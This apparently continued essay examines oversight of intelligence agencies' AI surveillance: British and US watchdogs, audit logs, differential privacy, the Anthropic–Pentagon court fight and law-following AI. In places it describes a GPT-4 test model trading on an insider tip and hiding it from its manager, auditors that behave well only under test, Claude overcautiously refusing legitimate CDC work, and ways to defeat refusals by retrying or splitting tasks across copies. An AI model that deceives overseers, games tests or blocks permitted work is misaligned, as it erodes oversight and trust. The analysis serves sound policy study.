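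Overseers often lack several of these things. interface's *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies* describes a survey of intelligence overseers from eleven democracies. All but one of the delegations said nobody tells them when an agency signs a new contract for commercial data, and none has binding power to delay or block one.

### What outsiders can learn about British agencies

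Privacy International, a London charity, investigated how intelligence agencies use AI and how British law regulates it. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, draws on leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public statements, because the agencies reveal little else. The charity concluded that agencies appear to use AI to gather and interpret vast amounts of public and private data. It thinks the AI can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. Governments that regulate AI still exempt intelligence agencies from many of the rules, so the British agencies work with "few guardrails or consequences".

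There is better evidence of what the agencies have bought than of how they use it. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would host the agencies' data. In 2025 the government gave its national-security investment fund an extra £330 million over four years for technologies that may include AI. The heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that they used AI to summarise material and find key information. None of this shows whose messages the AI is used to analyse or how often it is wrong. Intelligence chiefs may also promote tools that barely work and not mention more effective ones.

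Outsiders also can't tell whether an agency has no internal rules on AI or has good rules and keeps them secret, but an inspector with security clearance can. As New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence, Horsley (2026) reviewed how the country's intelligence agencies use AI and published a summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*. Canada's watchdog was starting a similar review in January 2026, according to *Canada's Spy Watchdog Reviews AI Use Across National Security Agencies* (Werner, 2026).

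### How well Britain's inspectors can check

The British government says the country already has independent oversight. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, set this out in a statement to Parliament, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025), almost a year before Privacy International published its study. He was presenting the annual report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, whose office inspects more than 600 public authorities. Surveillance warrants need approval from judges who work with Leveson, so the judges can stop an operation before it starts.

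IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 393 inspections, more than 300,000 approved applications and warrants, and generally good compliance. In 2024 the office also defined the AI it would examine as tools that help write warrant applications, carry out surveillance, analyse the results or decide what to delete, including AI features in ordinary office software. According to IPCO's *Policy Documents* (2025), inspectors particularly want to know whether AI increases the number of people an authority can investigate.

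The agencies face some checks on their use of AI, but those checks have little basis in law. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, Privacy International (2025) argued that governments had missed chances for nearly a decade to give AI tools a legal basis. A judge who approves the collection of data may therefore never consider the model later used to analyse it. The inspectorate's technical advisers have written a checklist for judging whether an AI model is a proportionate tool, with questions for each stage from the first idea to the use of its results. But IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework* states that the checklist is not the legal test of proportionality, and IPCO says it is not the office's policy either.

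Parliament has relaxed some controls. *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) examined a Home Office proposal for "light touch" rules on some bulk personal datasets, which mostly concern people of no interest to the agencies. A 2024 law introduced a new regime for such datasets.

The inspectorate, IPCO, has few people with the technical skill to test AI. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* reports that six part-time experts advise it, each contracted for 20 days a year, which together amounts to about half of one full-time job. IPCO's budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, after a cut of roughly 4 per cent. That is about a third of 1 per cent of the £4.5 billion combined budget of the three main intelligence agencies in 2024–25. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections.

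The office that inspects MI5 is also not fully independent. The Home Secretary, who signs MI5's warrants, sets the office's budget. MI5 once objected when the office tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law who had worked with privacy groups. The Home Office refused him security clearance, and a court later found the refusal unfair.

Overseers' access to information has depended heavily on trust. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to let the commissioner see certain documents, and released them only in September 2024, after the commissioner challenged the decision. The technical advisers have a legal power to demand information, but according to Computer Weekly they have never used it. Their chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, said the arrangement works well because it is based on trust, and more formality would only make it bureaucratic.

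MI5 has abused that trust at least twice. By 2016 it knew of serious problems with how it stored intercepted data, and staff compared parts of the system to the "Wild West", but it did not tell the inspectors. The other case concerned Agent X, a violent neo-Nazi who worked as an MI5 informant. MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny who its agents are. An officer departed from that policy when speaking to a BBC journalist, and MI5 later wrongly assured the courts and the inspectorate that it had kept to it. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes "serious and systemic failures" and notes that MI5's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry. An agency that can mislead its inspectors about an informant could also mislead them about an AI model, whose behaviour few of them know how to test.

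### The American board with one member

The United States has a separate watchdog for counter-terrorism programmes, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. It can examine classified programmes and publish its findings, but it cannot stop the programmes. In 2014 a 3–2 majority concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records lacked a valid legal basis.

President Trump fired the board's three Democratic members on 27 January 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board (Correct)* (2025) reported. They included Ed Felten, a computer scientist, and Travis LeBlanc. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a former official in Trump's Justice Department, remained. LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board needs at least three members to conduct business.

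Williams was still the board's only member in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The staff could issue reports under rules the board adopted while it had a quorum. One report that spring supported Section 702, and Senator Wyden dismissed the report as a call for more warrantless spying. The report may be right, but no member with a different view was there to question the staff's work or publish a dissent.

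Two of the fired members sued. The appeals court put their case on hold while the Supreme Court considered whether the president could fire a member of another independent agency (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended removal protections at independent agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). In November, James urged the appeals court to protect the board anyway (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). If the two members lose, future members will know that a critical report could get them fired.

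### Four features that weaken oversight

In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues argue that overseers would struggle even with better staffing, because four features of AI surveillance repeatedly let it escape legal controls. The paper proposes technical remedies for each feature.

| Feature | How it weakens oversight | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It takes in data on whole populations | Overseers cannot inspect the raw data | Differential privacy and public audit logs |
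| Nobody can explain its conclusions | Discrimination can go unnoticed for years | Explanations with mathematical guarantees |
| It makes predictions automatically | Officials penalise people on statistical suspicion, without a hearing | The same guaranteed explanations |
| It works in real time | Courts review its use months later | Tools that help people avoid recognition |

The paper's examples come from democracies and include the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI and an American programme that secretly scored air travellers. The paper presents British bulk interception as a case where overseers may not inspect raw data. That seems too strong, since British inspectors spent 48 days examining MI5's data handling in 2019. The other three features are harder to dispute. For example, a court that rules in October on the use of face recognition at a protest in May can't restore the protesters'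 anonymity.

A guaranteed explanation might prove that changing a person's religion and nothing else could move their risk score by no more than two points out of 100. This would give a court stronger evidence than the agency's word. But a model can use neighbourhood as a stand-in for religion, and so pass this test while still scoring members of one faith higher. Barez and colleagues also accept that agencies could disclose only the favourable parts of an explanation, and that researchers do not yet know how to produce such guarantees for large models.

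Barez and colleagues agree that privacy law and oversight are indispensable, but they don't accept the objection that policy, rather than technology, is the bottleneck. They argue that many countries can't check whether a black-box system obeys the laws they have passed, and that technical safeguards would give courts and regulators evidence to enforce those laws.

British experience partly supports the case for technical safeguards. Better records might have exposed MI5's false assurances much earlier. But according to Computer Weekly, a tribunal found in 2023 that successive home secretaries had kept signing MI5's warrants after clear indications that it was handling data unlawfully. Since they already had evidence and did not act on it, technical safeguards help most where an overseer is willing and able to act but lacks proof.

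Most of these safeguards also depend on the agency to install them and leave them running. They work much better on a government that accepts limits than on one that refuses them, because a government can switch off a log, ignore what it shows, or fire the people who read it.

### Records that officials cannot quietly change

A tamper-evident log is a list of actions where any later change can be detected. Each new entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, like the fingerprints used to check a model's file. If an analyst searches for a judge on Monday and deletes the record on Friday, the entry after it will still contain the deleted record's fingerprint. The analyst could hide the deletion by recalculating all the later fingerprints, but if a court receives the latest fingerprint every evening, the recalculated ones will not match the court's copies. The analyst could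 then change only the current day's entries without being detected, and sending copies more often would shorten that period.

The log can't reveal a search that was never recorded, such as one run on a copy of the database. Inspectors can look for missing entries by arranging unannounced searches and checking whether the log includes them. If the software omits one search in ten at random, the chance that all the test searches appear is 12 per cent with 20 searches and about 0.5 per cent with 50. But an agency that can recognise the test searches can pass by making sure those are logged.

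A complete log can still contain false entries. An analyst can search for a former spouse and give "counter-terrorism" as the reason. To catch this, an inspector has to compare the stated reason with the evidence in the file.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to develop logs that attach a zero-knowledge proof to each of a model's conclusions. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency could use one to prove that an approved version of its model produced a person's score without revealing that person's messages. Charities and journalists could then check a public log to verify compliance. The proof would not show whether the model deserved approval. Barez and colleagues describe the existing building blocks for such logs as brittle.

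### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about any one person by adding randomness to it. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy the person can lose. At ε = 0, the result is equally likely whatever the person's record contains, so it reveals nothing about them. A larger ε gives weaker protection.

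For example, officials might want to know how many of a town's 10,000 residents went to a protest. Each resident secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A protester therefore has a 75 per cent chance of saying "yes", and anyone else has a 25 per cent chance. The first probability is three times the second, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

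If 1,000 people went to the protest, about 3,000 will say yes: 750 protesters and 2,250 others. With no protesters, about 2,500 would have said yes. The officials double the difference of 500 to estimate that 1,000 people went, and this estimate is usually within about 170 of the true number. But a person who said yes has only a 25 per cent chance of having been there.

The protection weakens if officials ask again. If someone says yes five times, with new coin flips each time, the chance that they were at the protest rises to 96 per cent. The values of ε add up, here to about 5.5, so researchers speak of a "privacy budget" that somebody has to cap. The estimate is also less reliable for small groups. In a village of 100 people with ten protesters, it would typically be wrong by about nine.

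Barez and colleagues argue that strong privacy guarantees make each extra record less useful to a government that wants to watch everyone. This is true only if the randomness that protects privacy is added before the government gets the data, because an agency that already holds the true answers can read them. An agency hunting for one suspect also will not choose a method that makes answers about individuals unreliable.

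Differential privacy is better suited to publishing statistics about surveillance. An agency could report roughly how many people its software flagged in each city without revealing whether it had flagged any particular resident. That would remove one common excuse agencies give for publishing nothing, though the public would still need an inspector to confirm that the original counts were accurate.

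### Answering one question without showing the rest

Agencies often refuse inspection because the inspector would see too much. Structured transparency avoids this problem by giving the inspector only the answer to an agreed question.

Suppose a parliamentary committee wants to know how many journalists a spy agency is targeting. A journalists' union has the phone numbers of its 5,000 members but will not give them to the agency, and the agency will not show the union its targets. Each side encrypts its own list with a secret key, shuffles it and passes it to the other side, which encrypts it again. They use an encryption method in which the order of the two keys makes no difference, so a phone number on both lists becomes the same string of characters. The committee counts the matching strings and finds 12, without learning any of the phone numbers.

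The count is accurate only if the lists are. The agency could leave out its most embarrassing targets unless the committee can check that it submitted the list its systems actually use. The count would also miss a journalist's second phone if it isn't on the union's list. Repeated questions can reveal individuals. If the union removes one member from its list and the count falls from 12 to 11, it learns that this member is a target. The committee could prevent this by limiting the number of questions or adding random noise to the answers. It would also need someone with clearance to read the 12 files, because the count can't show whether the agency had good reasons for targeting those people.

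The same idea can limit the surveillance itself. A camera could compare passing faces with a court's list of missing people, report only the matches and immediately delete all other faces. This protection would depend on who can add names to the list, since an official who secretly added an opposition leader could track that person with a system that looks harmless to everyone else.

### Encryption and tools for citizens

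Safeguards generally need an agency's cooperation, but companies and their customers can adopt end-to-end encryption themselves. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries a message has no readable copy to hand over. This makes mass surveillance harder, since a state must hack phones or recruit informants to read messages instead of copying them all from a cable. But encryption does not usually hide who contacted whom, or when, and a state can use AI to infer a great deal from that information.

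A government can also use the law to undermine encryption. In January 2025 the British Home Secretary ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by end-to-end encryption. The public learned of the order only through a leak. Instead of complying, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, its end-to-end encryption service for cloud storage, from Britain. According to Computer Weekly, Leveson approved the order without consulting his technical advisers. His office will neither confirm nor deny that the order exists.

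Barez and colleagues also want researchers to build tools that make people's faces, voices or internet traffic harder for machines to recognise, and they welcome AI models that run on a person's own device. They argue that making recognition even somewhat less accurate makes repression more expensive. They concede that these tools shift the work of protection from institutions to individuals, help disadvantaged people least, and may stop working when the recognition software improves. A state can also ban the tools or treat anyone who uses them as suspicious, much as officials in Xinjiang treated silent phones.

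### Using AI to audit surveillance

An AI auditor could read every record in a log that human inspectors can only sample. In the earlier example, 200 reviewers could check 9,600 of a million daily decisions, which gave them about a 9 per cent chance of seeing at least one of ten mishandled cases.

Now suppose that an auditing model reads all million records, catches 90 per cent of the mishandled cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 10,000 records. The reviewers could check almost all of them and would find, on average, between eight and nine of the ten mishandled cases. At 500 tokens a record and ten cents per million tokens, running the model would cost $50 a day. These error rates are assumptions, and deliberate misuse may be much harder to spot, but the gain is so large that even a considerably worse auditor would be worth having.

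AI could also check an agency's statements against its files. In the Agent X case, a model given both MI5's assurances and the agent's file might have found the contradiction, but only if MI5 had handed over the whole file.

Overseers have been slow to use AI in their own work. IPCO began exploring it in late 2024 and promised not to outsource decisions to it. Calder told Computer Weekly that IPCO's use of AI was outside her panel's remit, so the experts best placed to design an auditing model were not working on one. In the United States, PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that the board used no AI of the kind that federal rules cover and did not expect to.

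Someone must also check the auditing software. Like any other monitoring software, it should come from a different developer than the system it monitors, although models from different developers can still make similar mistakes.

Reading a sample of the cases that the auditor cleared is a weak check. If inspectors read 300 of them and find nothing wrong, the auditor could still be missing misuse in about 1 per cent of the cases it clears, or 9,900 a day. A better method is to plant known violations among the real records and count how many the auditor catches. The planted cases should include improper searches for politicians from every party, and both searches that would help the government and searches that would harm it. Otherwise, an auditor with a secret loyalty could catch every test case and still ignore misuse by the person it serves. Inspectors also have to make the planted records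 look ordinary, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested.

An AI auditor that reads everything would be a powerful surveillance tool. If it could send whole files to the inspectorate, a hacker or a dishonest inspector could use it to spy on the population. It should run on isolated machines inside the agency and report only case numbers and its reasons for flagging them, which inspectors can follow up under their own legal powers. The inspectorate should hold the keys to those machines and choose the model, because an agency director who could retrain the auditor would control the evidence of the agency's own misconduct.

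## Using suppliers' refusals and rules inside the models

An inspectorate checks what an agency is already doing, but the company that supplies the AI can object earlier, by forbidding certain uses in its contract or by training the model to refuse them. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over such limits, and each side has won one case.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms were looser than the public ones, allowing offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI picks a target and fires without a human decision. The Pentagon did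 not treat those limits as a danger at the time. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

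On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and indispensable.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

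Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. OpenAI said that its contract allowed use for all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance. In March, after public criticism, it announced new wording that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. It also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use its models without another change to the contract. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work without a public dispute.

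OpenAI's added wording covers purchased data, which American law largely lets agencies use. But the word "intentional" could exclude messages that an agency collects from Americans while targeting foreigners. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor that had just replaced his company.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argued that a vendor should not restrict lawful military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whereas the president answers to voters and the Defense Secretary answers to Congress.

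The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Amodei later confirmed Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

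Amodei replied for Anthropic, writing to the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

Gaps in the American rules on purchased data and Section 702 searches support Anthropic on this point, because they mean a promise to stay within the law still allows a good deal of mass surveillance. But Anthropic's own limit protected only Americans, so its terms would have let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse the messages of the engineer in Istanbul described earlier.

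The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) supported Anthropic in court, but its *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objects to people's exposure to surveillance depending on "closed-door contract negotiations between a few powerful people". EFF blames Congress for failing to pass privacy safeguards, which leaves the public reliant on what private companies will agree to.

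EFF makes the strongest of the three arguments for protecting people over the long term. A statute would bind every supplier and every agency, and a government would need a public vote to repeal it. It would also answer the Pentagon's complaint, since elected legislators would have set the limit. Until Congress passes one, though, a contract may be the only rule on what the AI does with lawfully collected data.

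### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
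| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that a company's disagreement could make it a potential saboteur. The government appealed on 2 April, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026).

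In August, Lin issued a final ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during combat. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Michael also counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk.

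The government's other actions made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in sensitive work. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic for its views.

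The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. He noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users.

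The two judges also read the law broadly. It covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, with or without a bad motive. By that definition, a company can be a supply-chain risk because of a restriction it discloses openly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns that an ordinary licence term could now expose a contractor to exclusion. It had backed Anthropic in the case, but its warning follows from the majority's definition.

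Both rulings can take effect because they concern different laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it can't stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its civilian business. Other agencies can use Claude again. Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 law, so Michael could say in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* that Anthropic was still a designated risk.

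The two courts contradict each other on free speech. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the passage in which Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted against the company only when he rejected the contract term.

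That chronology is good evidence that the refusal triggered the punishment, but it does not explain why the punishment went so far beyond ending a contract. Lin's account explains that better. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) accepts that retaliating against a company for declining to take part in something is not automatically retaliation for speech, but finds evidence of an illegal motive in Trump's and Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic as "woke" and "sanctimonious".

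Neither ruling gives a supplier the right to keep both its restrictions and its government contract. EFF notes that even Lin left open whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology count as protected speech. A supplier that refuses to help with surveillance may therefore lose the government's business, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling it may also lose its place in other contractors' military work.

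The litigation continues. The government said it would appeal against Lin's August ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that they would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

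### Rules inside the model

A supplier can prohibit certain uses by contract, and it can also train the model to respond differently when a customer requests them anyway. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told the court that this training makes Claude follow general principles such as "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom".

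The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has one absolute rule on power: Claude must never help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to take part, as a soldier or an official might. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by asking whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check it, and whether they are acting openly. Freedom from undue surveillance is one of many values that Claude has to weigh against the benefits of helping.

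OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The 2025 edition named mass surveillance among the severe harms that nobody should use its models to cause. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and an instruction is ordinarily the best evidence of what someone wants. The model must stay within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

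The two documents largely overlap, but they leave the model to judge different questions. Suppose a police analyst asks for a list of everyone who criticised the mayor last month. Under OpenAI's approach, the model starts from what the analyst wants and checks whether helping would cross a boundary or be likely to cause harm. Anthropic's approach puts more weight on whether the police are using their power legitimately, which the model may be unable to tell from a single request. If someone had threatened the mayor, the police would have a good reason to look for that person, but that would hardly justify listing every critic.

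The constitution also bears on the Pentagon's fear of sabotage. It allows Claude to object openly and decline, but not to deceive its operators, secretly do poor work or resist shutdown. If training reliably produced that behaviour, an officer would at least know that Claude had refused and could give the job to someone else. But training does not guarantee it, and government lawyers told Lin that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware.

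Both documents have the weakness that EFF sees in contracts. The company that wrote each one can change it without a legislature's approval, as OpenAI did in October.

### Law-following AI and two orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose basing a model's refusals on the law instead of on a company's values. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. The agents would have to obey a broad set of rules, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The researchers contrast them with "AI henchmen", which commit any crime their masters order if they are likely to get away with it.

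Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think that is no longer necessary, because language models can already read statutes and reason about them. Their proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents, which does not require giving the agents rights.

If a president's aide tells an intelligence agency's AI to read the private messages of a rival candidate's staff, with no warrant and no foreign-intelligence purpose, the order is clearly illegal and a law-following AI should refuse it. If every copy of the model refuses, the aide can't get around the refusal by switching to another copy, the way Nixon got around officials by dismissing them.

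The aide could instead tell the AI that the campaign has contacts with a foreign spy, a claim the AI may have no independent way to check. He could also produce a memo from a government lawyer declaring the search legal. Justice Department lawyers gave this kind of approval to an NSA programme of surveillance without warrants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2004 new officials at the department decided that part of the programme had no sound legal basis, and several were ready to resign before President Bush agreed to changes. An AI that accepts every memo from the executive gives little protection, but one that relies on its own reading of the law might block a lawful operation. It would be safer for the AI to refuse any order that targets a politician, a journalist or a judge until a court rules on it, and for any emergency exception to be visible to that court.

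The second order is lawful but oppressive. The agency has bought location data for a whole city, and an official asks the AI to list everyone who attended both a certain mosque and a protest in the same week. If the law permits the purchase and the analysis, a law-following AI has no grounds to refuse.

| How the AI decides | Reading a rival's messages | Listing people from purchased data | Main danger |
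|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Complies | Complies | A ruler can use it against anyone |
| Follows the law | Refuses, unless someone misleads it | Complies if the law allows it | A legislature can legalise oppression |
| Judges legitimacy itself | Should refuse | May refuse | It can overrule an elected government, perhaps wrongly |

Anthropic's constitution addresses the second order. It says that Claude's support for checks on power need not depend on the law requiring them, since existing laws may not account for AI. That offers some protection where the law is out of date, but it also strengthens the Pentagon's objection, because the limit then comes from a company's idea of legitimacy.

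Following the law is the better minimum requirement for government systems, because a court can say what the law is and correct an AI that misreads it. This requirement also fits the Pentagon's position, since an official who wants AI for every lawful purpose has no obvious reason to object if it refuses unlawful ones. It would leave the list of worshippers and protesters to the legislature, which could ban the analysis for every agency and every model at once.

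### Whether models actually refuse

The court record shows that in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency, that had nothing to do with oppression. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Lin's order found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the solution. The episode shows that refusals can block a legitimate user, which supports part of the Pentagon's argument, and that a special version can remove them.

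The evidence on surveillance is less encouraging. In the experiments by Desai and colleagues described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote more than half of the anonymous reviews, so it cannot have refused most of the requests. Naming one reviewer for a research project may be harmless, but a government could use the same request to identify a critic. The suspected Chinese operation that Anthropic disrupted had also been misusing Claude, so refusals had not been enough to prevent the misuse.

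A model may also break a rule that it can state correctly. In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a simulated job as a stock trader. A simulated manager pressed it for better results and told it that insider trading was forbidden, and then a colleague passed on an inside tip. In most runs GPT-4 traded on the tip and hid the reason from its manager. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current models. The test design is still useful because it puts a model under pressure instead of asking it whether insider trading is wrong.

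A test of surveillance AI could use pairs of orders that differ in one fact, such as whether a judge has signed a warrant. A law-following model should obey only the legal order. Testers should then try a forged warrant, an angry superior and a claim of emergency. They should also split the illegal order into tasks for separate copies of the model. One copy could translate messages, another could list the people in them and a third could match the names to addresses, so no copy would see enough to recognise what the agency was doing.

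A user may also get around a model's refusal by repeating the request. A general remembers refusing an order, but a user can start again with a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of the refusal. If a model refuses an illegal request nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 22 times has a 90 per cent chance of getting it to comply at least once. Models tend to repeat their answers, so the user could need many more attempts, but one success may be enough. A log of refusals would let inspectors detect the repeated requests well before the user had made 22 attempts.

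Wrong refusals matter too, because they give officials a reason to remove the rule. Suppose an agency makes a million requests a day, ten of them illegal. A model that refuses 90 per cent of the illegal requests and 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones will stop nine abuses and about 1,000 legitimate tasks. Officials will see that almost every refusal is a mistake and ask for a version that never refuses. The supplier could reduce this pressure by sending doubtful cases to a human lawyer within minutes, though that brings back the need for staff.

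### How a government can get round a refusal

The simplest way for a government to get around a supplier's refusal is to change supplier. Suppose five companies make good enough models and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is only 33 per cent. In practice, their decisions will be linked, because each can see what happened to the last company that refused. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling leaves other American companies open to punishment for rejecting the Pentagon's demands.

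Employees could push their companies the other way. OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief in their own names supporting Anthropic, even though their employers compete with it. Because skilled researchers can leave, this pressure gives suppliers a reason to hold to a common limit. Employees will have less influence if AI takes over most of the research.

A government can also ask for a special version of a model, and the supplier may see little of how that version is used. Claude Gov's monitoring software records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's requests or switch off a model already in place. These limits helped Anthropic in Lin's court because they showed that it had no hidden way to interfere with military operations. They also mean that if the Pentagon had used Claude to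 watch Americans in breach of the contract, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak.

The model's training would still offer some resistance, if the supplier had left it in. Anthropic says its published constitution covers its general-access models, and that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A legislator who reads the constitution therefore cannot tell from it which rules the agency's version follows, and should ask for that version's instructions and test results.

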